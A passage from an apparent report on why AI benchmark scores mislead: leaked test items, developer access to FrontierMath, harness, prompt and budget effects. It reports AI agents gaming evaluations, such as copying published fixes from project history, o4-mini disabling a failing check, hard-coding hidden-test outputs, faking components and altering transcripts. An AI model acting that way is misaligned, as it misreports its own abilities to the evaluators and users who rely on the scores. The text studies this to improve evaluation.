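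The contract also required Epoch AI to get permission before making OpenAI's involvement public. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. It then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them until after contributors and others had raised concerns.

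Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about these terms. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI accepts that it should have communicated with them more systematically. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part.

Epoch AI's account doesn't suggest that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit from access without training on them. It could, for example, collect training material on the same topics or release whichever version of a model scored best. Withholding only the solutions offers partial protection, because a developer with the problem statements could ask mathematicians or a stronger model to solve them.

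### A small test of whether access helped

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI withheld the statements and solutions of the other 20. If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28 than on the other 20.

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on all 48 problems twice, once in OpenAI's web app and once in its own harness. The model solved six problems each time. Four were the same in both runs, so it solved eight problems at least once:

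| Problems | Solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from OpenAI | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Available to OpenAI | 3 of 28 | 11% |

The difference is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce, which is mildly reassuring. So is the result for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved only one fewer problem than GPT-5 Pro did in the web app, even though Google has no such access.

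But eight problems are too few to prove much. If the eight were drawn at random from the 48, at least five would come from the held-out group about 18% of the time. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. If GPT-5 Pro had solved two of the three available problems only because OpenAI had seen them, we couldn't tell from these figures. They make a very large advantage from that access unlikely, but don't rule out a small one, and they apply only to this model.

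### What secrecy costs

Testing a hosted model reveals the test items to its developer, because the prompts go to the developer's servers. To compare GPT-5 Pro with its rivals, Epoch AI entered the 48 problems into web apps run by OpenAI, Google and xAI. Deng and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the commercial tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so these companies may have received parts of the start-ups' code as the agents worked. The evaluator doesn't send the stored answers, but a strong model may work them out. A developer can promise not to keep the prompts or train on them, but outsiders usually can't check whether it keeps that promise.

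An evaluator can avoid the problem by running open models on its own computers, as Deng and colleagues did. This isn't possible with most frontier models, because their developers don't release the weights. A private test set therefore becomes less private once it is used on these models, and each new round of testing relies on the developers not to train on the items.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. OpenAI could audit the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because anyone can download them, and it estimated that about 30% were broken. Deng and colleagues built the held-out tasks in a similar way, so many of those are probably broken too, but outsiders can't check. A benchmark's makers may also have to limit what they publish about private items. To avoid revealing the commercial tasks, Deng and colleagues analysed model failures only on the public ones, so readers know much less about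 why scores on the commercial set were so low.

Dekoninck and colleagues take the opposite approach with MathArena and publish the questions and the models' responses, which lets readers find errors and judge whether a question is worthwhile. They made an exception for Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical programming problems without publishing the answers. They graded models' answers by entering them on the site, and they keep the confirmed answers private, as the site's rules require. Anyone can read these questions, but a developer would have to solve them or find a leaked solution before training on the answers.

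For other benchmarks, a reasonable compromise is to publish some items, keep the rest private and let independent auditors inspect the private ones under a confidentiality agreement. Epoch AI would need OpenAI's permission to do this with the problems OpenAI owns.

### Items newer than the model

Benchmark makers don't have to keep items secret if they use each one before it can reach a model's training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes an informal test that showed why an item's date matters. GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. The sample was small, but a difference this large is hard to explain by chance alone.

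LiveCodeBench, introduced in 2024, made this kind of comparison systematic by recording the publication date of each problem from several programming contest sites. Evaluators could then test a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. The LiveCodeBench paper reported that some DeepSeek models' scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after about the time of the models' release, which suggested that earlier problems had leaked into their training data.

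Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, applied the idea to real software projects. They work for Nebius, a cloud computing company. Their system finds tasks without manual work, in four steps:

1. It collects pull requests linked to GitHub issues and filters them much as Jimenez and colleagues did for SWE-bench. This reduced about 450,000 pull requests to 153,400.
2. A language model reads each project's files, writes instructions for installing it and revises them if the installation fails.
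3. The system runs the tests before and after the human fix to confirm that they detect it, as for SWE-bench.
4. Another model labels each task for the clarity of the issue, the fairness of the tests and the difficulty.

This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and the researchers chose 294 tasks for the first benchmark. The leaderboard highlights any result that includes issues older than the model's release. Training data normally ends some time before release, so a highlighted result may still be clean.

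Automating the screening makes it weaker. Badertdinov and colleagues compared the model's labels with human judgements and found that it was right about whether tests were fair only 67% of the time. It was right about whether issues were clear 79% of the time, but giving every issue the more common label would have been right 80% of the time. Users therefore can't rely on these labels to remove tasks with unfair tests.

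Unfair tasks also complicate comparisons with older benchmarks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Leaks may have raised the first score, but the SWE-rebench tasks were also screened less carefully, which probably lowered the second.

Comparing two versions of the same model reduces this problem. On SWE-bench Verified, the March version beat the December one by 4.5 percentage points. On the newest SWE-rebench tasks, it scored 0.6 points lower, so the gain on SWE-bench Verified could have come from leaks. But it scored 2.6 points higher on tasks from January, so the evidence for leaks is weak.

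### MathArena's monthly editions

MathArena retires each monthly edition of ArXivMath after three months. Of the 387 questions made between December 2025 and October 2026, 157 were still active in October. ArXivLean changes only every three months, because formal statements take a lot of work to prepare.

Replacing questions this often limits how long a leak can affect the scores. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for any remaining effect by comparing each model's results on editions from before and after the model's release. A model that had learned leaked answers should do worse on the later editions. They report that results were almost always very consistent but give no figures, so readers can't tell how large a drop they would have counted as inconsistent.

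This check is more informative when it includes other models, because a new edition may be harder. From September to October, the ArXivMath scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon fell by between one and five points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 64.2% to 45.7%. If Kimi came out between the two editions, its larger drop might be a sign of a leak. But each edition has only about 50 questions, so chance could also account for much of the drop.

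New questions can't protect a benchmark against distributional contamination, which is training on similar questions. Dekoninck and colleagues showed this by applying their question-writing process to older papers. They produced almost 6,000 questions, had a larger model answer them, and trained a small Qwen model on the answers. Its accuracy on later questions rose by 2.8 percentage points for ArXivMath and 10.6 for a version of BrokenArXiv that asks whether a statement is true. The model may have become better at mathematics, more familiar with this style of question, or both. In coding, Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 tasks partly so that developers could train agents on them.

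### Comparing scores when the items change

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same items. If the items change every month, a higher score may mean that the model is better or that the items are easier. The evaluators may also change the test conditions. SWE-rebench (2026) gives these scores for two models on its January and February tasks:

| Model | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% |
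| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |

Both models scored 14 to 21 points higher a month later because the benchmark had changed. The February tasks were different, and Nebius had also removed an 80-step limit, stopped showing models worked examples and, for some tasks, supplied the names of functions that the tests call. We can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. The two models also swapped ranks, but a lead of about one point on 57 tasks is weak evidence that one model is better.

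One solution is to repeat some items across editions. Suppose an older model scored 60% on a spring edition and a newer one scored 60% on an autumn edition, with 20 items appearing in both. If the older model solved 10 of the shared items and the newer one solved 14, the newer model is probably stronger and the rest of the autumn edition is probably harder. But the shared items stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak. If the newer model had seen some of them in training, it would look stronger than it was. Makers can reduce this risk by keeping the shared items private and replacing a few at a time.

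Evaluators can also run older models on each new edition. This avoids reusing items, but it costs more, and developers eventually withdraw old models.

Dekoninck and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability from all available results, including those on retired editions. The statistical model then predicts how an AI model would do on current questions it hasn't attempted. To test this, they hid an AI model's results on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank models with similar scores.

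### Removing problems after they are solved

Once someone publishes a solution to an unsolved problem, that solution can leak into training data. To test a future model on FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI suggests removing every conjecture solved before that model's training cutoff and comparing all the models on the rest.

This requires a reliable cutoff date, and it can make the benchmark much harder. A comparison that included a model trained on data up to 29 October would exclude the 17 conjectures solved by then, leaving 51. The only two that GPT-6 Astra solved in its official run are among those 17, so its score would fall from 3% to zero. Removing the problems known to be solvable leaves those that may be beyond every model, so all the models in a fair comparison may score zero.

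Epoch AI points out that a model's failure on the removed problems can still be evidence. If a later model can't solve a conjecture that an earlier one solved, even though its training data may have included a solution, the later model is probably weaker at mathematics. A single failure is only weak evidence, because Astra solved two of its five conjectures in just one of three attempts.

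## Answers looked up during the test

A model that never saw a benchmark in training can still find the answers during the test. When a coding task comes from a real project, an agent with internet access may find the published fix online. Even without internet access, the agent may find the fix in its copy of the project if the benchmark's makers forgot to remove later versions.

Angulo and colleagues call looking up answers during a test *acquired* contamination, a fifth type alongside the four that reach a model through its training data. Whether it happens depends on the model, what the harness lets it access and what it does in a given run. The same benchmark can therefore give a clean score in one laboratory and an inflated one in another, so its makers can't guarantee a clean score. Only the people running the test can check, and few report doing so. In Angulo and colleagues' audit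 of published results, 21 documents described evaluations where a model could have looked up answers, and only one fully reported how the evaluators had dealt with this.

### How much lookup raises a score

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, measured the effect in June 2026. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing which had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the published fix, rather than working one out, in 63% of the successful attempts. Cursor then removed the projects' histories, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

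The score fell much less than it would have if Opus had needed to look up every fix it retrieved. A score of 87.1% means about 637 solved tasks, and 63% of those is about 401. Without those 401, the score would have fallen to about 32%. Opus must therefore have looked up many fixes that it could also have worked out or remembered from training.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a frontier model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. Some of the other 114 may have failed by chance. But the paper also cites a separate study in which blocking lookups turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes, an imbalance that chance alone would not produce.

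Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because its own model, Composer 2.5, competes with Opus, and the company promotes its own benchmark, built from unpublished code. But Composer's score fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the study more convincing. The fall in scores is better evidence than the 63% figure, since Jain doesn't give an error rate for the auditor, though some of the fall could come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

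Lookup can change rankings too. These are some of Cursor's results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at the highest effort setting tested:

| Model | Ordinary environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

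Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.6 swap places. The gaps between some neighbouring models are small enough to be due to chance, but anyone who used the first column to choose between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.6 would probably have picked the weaker model.

### Differences between models

In 2025, successful lookups seemed rare. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old test records and found that in at least 0.1% of runs, a model had solved a SWE-bench Verified task by looking up newer code.

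Datacurve found much higher rates on SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve marked more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for each of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as "CHEATED", because the model had read the fix in the task's own files. A summary of a Datacurve talk from AI Engineer (2026) gives rates for attempts to look up the fix, successful or not: 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. The summary doesn't give the number of runs, and Datacurve sells a competing benchmark. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro when Cursor closed the routes to the fixes. If the model had been looking up fixes as often in Cursor's tests as in Datacurve's, it could have solved nearly all of the affected tasks without them.

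In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which makes SWE-Bench Pro, examined only runs that had passed. On tasks that all the compared models passed, the share with a confirmed violation, usually a solution taken from the project's history, rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

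A model that stops copying may fail the task instead, which removes the task from this count. But this explains little of the improvement at Anthropic, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to better behaviour, because the runs differed in what the models could access. Astra's zero could mean that it didn't look for solutions or that it had less opportunity to find them.

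Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines benchmarks into widely used indices, has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in both its Intelligence Index and its Coding Agent Index, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The current lists in the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and *Coding Agent Indexの方法論* (in Japanese) also omit SWE-Bench Pro. Besides being vulnerable to lookup, the benchmark had broken tasks, which OpenAI found.

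### Attempts when there is nothing to find

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems. Some models gave up sooner than others, and some moved on to more specialised searches. These attempts couldn't raise a score, but they could waste part of a model's budget.

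Gui argues that the behaviour is a shortcut models learned in reinforcement learning environments that leaked answers, not a sign of intelligence. An incident at the AI developer Poolside makes this plausible. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%. They traced the jump to project history left in the task files.

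This is only one model, and there are other possible explanations. A model trained to be persistent might search everything it can access when it gets stuck, which would also fit Gui's finding about hard problems. The prompt matters too, since Jain found that attempts became more frequent when the model was told to keep working without stopping.

### Looking up an answer and tampering with the grader

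Looking up an answer changes what the model knows, while grader tampering, or *grader gaming*, changes how the grader treats whatever the model submits. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes a case of grader tampering in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a fault that made a check inside a program fail. The model disabled the check instead, so the tests passed but the fault remained.

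A copied fix normally works, because the project's maintainers adopted it. Lookup therefore exaggerates what a model can do by itself, while tampering can earn credit for work that nobody has done. The two also need different remedies, because a copied fix should pass any fair test, however thorough, and a model cut off from the internet can still exploit a weak grader.

Some cases involve both. Jain describes an agent that obtained the hidden tests and then hard-coded the exact error message they required. Blocking one shortcut can also lead a model to try another. When Dan and colleagues blocked internet access, some models that couldn't download a software component made a fake one outside the code they submitted. These attempts passed in the agent's own environment but failed when the researchers graded the submitted code in a clean copy of that environment.

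### Whether lookup is cheating

An agent given a bug report and internet access, with no instructions about where it may look, may find the maintainers' own fix. In ordinary work, a user would usually be pleased with that. Jain accepts that some tests are meant to measure how well agents use everything around a project, and that broad access can be part of the task. On this view, a retrieved fix is a fair success. But the score then mixes two skills, finding existing fixes and writing new ones, and only the second helps with a bug that nobody has fixed.

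NIST, CAISI's parent agency, takes the opposite view. Its *Background* judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt states no rule and the model didn't realise it was doing anything wrong. The benchmark is supposed to reproduce the situation of the programmers who first fixed these faults, and they had no future version to copy. So every retrieved success makes the score too high and puts models that did the work themselves at a disadvantage in the comparison.

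Luo and colleagues distinguish "unearned" passes from violations. They call any pass that doesn't reflect the intended ability unearned, but call it a violation only if the record shows that the model deliberately exploited the test in a way that affected its grade. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models used cheating strategies they disavowed when asked, which is some evidence that models know what evaluators want.

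NIST's definition is more useful for interpreting a score, because a retrieved answer adds the same number of points whatever the model's motive. Calling a model dishonest requires stronger evidence, ideally that it broke a clear rule. CAISI found that its own prompts had not always included such a rule. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI had not told models not to look up published solutions.

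Some benchmark tasks include the answer in the question. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several SWE-bench Verified tasks whose issue text spells out the whole fix. A model that uses this text isn't cheating, but the task tests very little.

### Sealing the environment

The most direct remedy is to block access to the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access and no project history from after the original issue. Removing internet access has drawbacks. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents mostly used the internet to install software, which is a normal part of the job. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some issues link to pages that an offline agent can't open. CAISI now runs coding tests fully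 offline, but in cybersecurity tests it allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites.

Agents with only partial internet access can still find answers. Cursor's restricted environment let agents install software packages, and CAISI had earlier found that o3 read a fix in a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair. New tasks whose solutions were never published, such as DeepSWE's, remove the most obvious source of answers, but copies of a benchmark's own files can also end up online. One agent in Cursor's study found a website that displayed SWE-bench's reference solutions and hidden tests.

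Removing one copy of a leftover solution can also leave another behind. Luo and colleagues deleted the history that had exposed the solution to one SWE-Bench Pro task, and the answer no longer appeared when they repeated the model's original steps. But in one of seven new attempts, a model found protected material elsewhere in the environment. After they removed that copy too, no model reached the material in the next set of attempts. Evaluators therefore need to test a repair with new attempts as well as by repeating the old exploit, though a few clean attempts can't prove that there is no other way to find the solution.

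For the revised SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues let agents contact only the server running the model. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks. The best models of 2026 therefore don't need to look up answers to do well on this benchmark. But the fixes are older than the models, so the models may have memorized some of them during training, which no restriction during the test can prevent.

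### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records the agent's messages, its commands and their results. Reading thousands of them by hand would take too long, so evaluators use language models to flag suspicious ones for people to check. CAISI found that these models were more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It also combined the verdicts of several models, because a single model sometimes made mistakes.

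People also sometimes disagree about whether a passing run is legitimate. Two of Luo's collaborators independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation, and agreed on 31. The automated system gave the same label for all 31. This is good evidence that it handles clear cases well, but the other eight runs were the difficult ones, and there was no agreed label to check the system against.

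Transcripts can also reveal differences in test conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without. A model may also tamper with the transcripts, which is a more serious breach. Angulo and colleagues note that transcripts from the July 2026 OpenAI evaluation incident contained alterations, so they recommend separately monitoring the environment's boundary.

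### Scoring the affected runs

Once evaluators have found retrieved answers, they have to decide how to count them. Applied to Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8, the options give very different scores:

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Count retrieved answers as successes | 87.1% |
| Remove those tasks from the total | about 72% |
| Count retrieved answers as failures | about 32% |
| Run every task again in the restricted environment | 73.0% |

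NIST suggests discarding affected runs if there are few of them, and automatically marking them as failures if there are many. Marking them as failures enforces a rule against lookup, since breaking the rule could otherwise raise a model's score. But 32% is far too low as an estimate of what Opus 4.8 could do unaided.

Automatic rules can also fail runs in which the agent didn't cheat. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* describes a policy of counting a successful run as failed if the agent used certain commands for viewing a project's history. Programmers often read the history to find out why someone wrote the code a certain way, so an agent could break this rule without seeing the solution.

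Removing the affected tasks happens to give almost the same result here as rerunning the benchmark. Removal would be less accurate if a model looked up answers mainly on hard tasks, as in Gui's experiment, because the remaining tasks would be easier than the full set. A new run in a sealed environment avoids this bias but costs as much as the original test.

Evaluators who can't rerun a test can at least disclose the problem. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends comparing models on cleaned-up tasks or stating that solutions were accessible. Luo and colleagues propose reporting the *integrity gap*, the share of passes that were unearned, next to the score. If Cursor's auditor was right, Opus 4.8's score of 87.1% would have appeared with a gap of at least 63%.

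## How test conditions change the result

Besides internet access, evaluators choose other settings, such as the wording of the prompt and the amount of memory on the computer that runs the agent's code. Because of these choices, two careful evaluators can test the same model on the same items with the same grader and still publish scores several points apart. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI describes these settings, from the prompt to the servers that run the model. Many have little effect alone, but the effects can add up.

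### Prompts, temperature and reasoning effort

Even a multiple-choice test has no standard prompt. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running it and found three different prompts and default *temperatures* ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model picks the most likely one.

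When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same settings, so the experiment showed no clear effect from changing them.

A prompt can distort a score more if it interferes with how a particular model works. On MathArena, Gemini 3 Flash at first scored far below what Google reported, and it failed some easy problems while solving harder ones. Dekoninck and colleagues traced this to the phrase "think step by step" in their prompt, which made the model stop reasoning too early. They have since removed the phrase from all their prompts.

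Answer format requirements can also lower scores. The older model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI attributes this to responses that scored zero because they didn't follow the required format.

Many models also have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) turned reasoning off for a Qwen model on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its score fell by 11 percentage points in one harness but rose by two to three points in two others. Eleven points is only five tasks, so chance may explain much of the difference.

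Sometimes the effort setting never reaches the model. Early services that hosted gpt-oss ran it at medium effort whatever the evaluator requested. Dekoninck and colleagues noticed this because they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's scores, so they ran the model on their own computers. Epoch AI found a similar fault at one hosting company, where the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

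### Tools

When MathArena began testing models on Project Euler in September 2025, it let them run code up to 20 times per problem, which was enough for the models of the time. A few months later, a user suspected that this limit was lowering the scores of some open models. Dekoninck and colleagues raised it to 200, and DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Closed models gained less because they had followed the instruction to stay within the original limit.

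The old limit was the same for every model, so in that sense the test was fair. But it measured whether a model could solve a problem within 20 calls, which few users would care about.

Strong models can sometimes manage without a particular tool. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, and in a separate test removed the command line. In each test, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one.

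### Why studies disagree about harnesses

Epoch AI considers the harness the most influential part of the benchmark setup. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. MathArena, however, found almost no effect on ArXivMath. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 40.4% and 42.7% on the August edition in three different harnesses, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 45.3% and 48.1% on the September edition in four. In each case, the highest and lowest scores differed by less than two questions.

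Liu and Han measured how much of a harness effect could be chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. They also repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same as an unchanged rerun, while switching model changed 26%.

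They ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Where they ran a combination twice, the table gives the average:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |

The clearest difference is Qwen3.8-27B's low score in OpenCode. In 34 attempts, the model reached the length limit for a single response, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. All but one of those attempts failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit and reran 73 tasks where this had happened. The model passed 99 of 146 attempts, compared with 86 under the old limit. That is only six or seven more tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set, so cut-off responses may not explain the whole gap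 of eight to nine points.

OpenCode wasn't worse for every model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. A harness that looks better with one model may therefore be worse with another.

In other recent comparisons, the choice of harness also had a small average effect, with exceptions. Dan and colleagues tested three models on the revised SWE-Bench Pro and found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, while the task explained 32%. But one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests, comparing each of three harnesses with mini-SWE-agent. None of the three clearly improved any model's score, and scores clearly dropped in five of the twelve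 comparisons.

Some studies found larger effects partly because some harnesses were poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Another reason is that many studies ran each combination only once, and repeated runs of an unchanged setup can differ by up to six points.

Harness design matters more when a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited the window to 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness kept the full conversation in the window, and 72 when it shortened old tool results and intervened if the model got stuck. According to Epoch AI, weaker models also depend more on the harness.

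MathArena's questions probably require less from a harness, because a model can answer them without navigating a large project or editing many files. The comparison also covered only two models, neither among the leaders, so it doesn't show that every model on MathArena would score the same in another harness.

### One common harness or each model's own

An evaluator can run every model in the same harness or use the best harness available for each model. Epoch AI recommends a common harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. It recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the most capable models can do.

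A common harness gives every model the same instructions and tools, and makes the test easier for outsiders to repeat. But the same conditions may suit some models better than others, as OpenCode did. Training can increase this unevenness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower when researchers moved them to another.

Using each model's own harness avoids some of these handicaps and comes closer to what users get. The score then measures the model and software together, and a developer can raise it by improving either. Evaluators who customise a harness can also end up tuning it to the benchmark, and they may put more work into some models than others.

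In August 2026, MathArena began running models in their developers' own coding harnesses: GPT-6 Astra in Codex, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the Antigravity command-line tool. Models can use Python and the mathematics software SageMath but not the internet, because the papers containing the answers are online. Before the change, models answered ArXivMath questions without any tools. Scores from before and after August therefore come from different test conditions as well as different questions.

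The choice of harness may not matter much for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs in Anthropic's own harness, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Its lead of about two points in Claude Code on the larger set was not statistically significant. Running a model in both a common harness and its own, if the budget allows, would show whether a low score comes from a poor match between model and harness.

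### Inference budgets

For FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI gives each model a fixed budget of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. If the model reaches 660,000 tokens without answering, it has to submit an answer in its next message. At 1,000,000 the conversation ends, even if the model hasn't answered. Each Python calculation can run for at most 30 seconds.

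The forced submission reduces the number of problems a model fails just because it ran out of tokens. But a model that explores several approaches at length will still reach the token limit sooner than one that works concisely. Some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath Erdős, set the budget in money instead.

Scores can vary widely with budget and harness, as early results for OpenAI's o3 family show. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt with a Python tool. Epoch AI tested the public version and measured 11%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing or a different set of problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later explained that OpenAI's result relied on much longer reasoning than users could get. The 32% therefore reflected what the model could do with a large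 budget and was a poor guide to the performance customers could expect.

A low score can understate what a model can do. Angulo and colleagues argue that a claim that a model "cannot" do something describes the limits of the test unless the evaluator states the budget.

### Plotting score against cost

A single score doesn't show how much the evaluator spent to get it. In a plot of score against cost per item, each point represents a model with particular settings. Testing the same model with several budgets or effort levels produces a curve, which typically rises at first and then levels off as cost increases.

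The ranking of two models can change with the amount spent per item. Suppose model A scores 60% at $1 per item and 65% at $10, while model B scores 50% and 75%. A is the better choice at $1 per item and B at $10, but a leaderboard that tests both models at a single budget shows only one of these rankings.

MathArena publishes this kind of plot. These are some of its estimates across its current benchmarks:

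| Model | Cost per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 | $0.41 | 40.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.07 | 80.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3.70 | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.92 | 75.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $11.49 | 62.1% |

Of these five, only DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol are on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other model is both cheaper and more accurate. The other three cost more than GPT-6.1 Sol and score lower. They could still be better for particular work, as Opus 5.5 is on the Lean proofs in ArXivLean.

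The harness also affects how many tokens a model uses, sometimes much more than it affects the score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For a given model, scores differed by at most eight points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

That factor may reflect differences in token counting as much as differences between the harnesses. Goose, the harness with the lowest token use per solved task, apparently used about 28,000 with one model. Given its success rate and average of 18 turns, that is only about 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally sends the conversation so far to the model at every turn, so Goose's total probably leaves out some of these tokens.

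Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices, which are lower for text the model has recently processed. The most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks. These figures are a better guide to what a user would pay.

### API providers

Most evaluators reach models through an API, a service that takes prompts over the internet and returns the model's responses. Several companies may offer this service for the same open model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that the provider affected every model's score.

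Some providers rejected requests when they were busy. Others returned empty responses or cut responses off before the advertised limit. Service was noticeably worse for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than for the established Qwen3 models. Benchmark results are therefore less reliable soon after a model's release, when people most want to know how good it is.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on published scores. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed, but it normally clears all errors before reporting a score on its own leaderboard.

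The request format can also affect scores. On tau-bench, where a second model simulates the user, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own API and a widely used standard format. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that connecting to many models in the most convenient way can put some at a disadvantage.

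Faults of this kind can be hard to spot because they may affect only difficult problems. The API for the GLM models closed connections that had been idle for several minutes, so it failed when a problem needed long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost perfectly on the 2026 AIME, as Anthropic had reported, but did badly on a harder set of contest problems because it kept running out of tokens. Dekoninck and colleagues fixed this with an outdated setting, despite a software warning against using it.

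### Anthropic's experiment with machine resources

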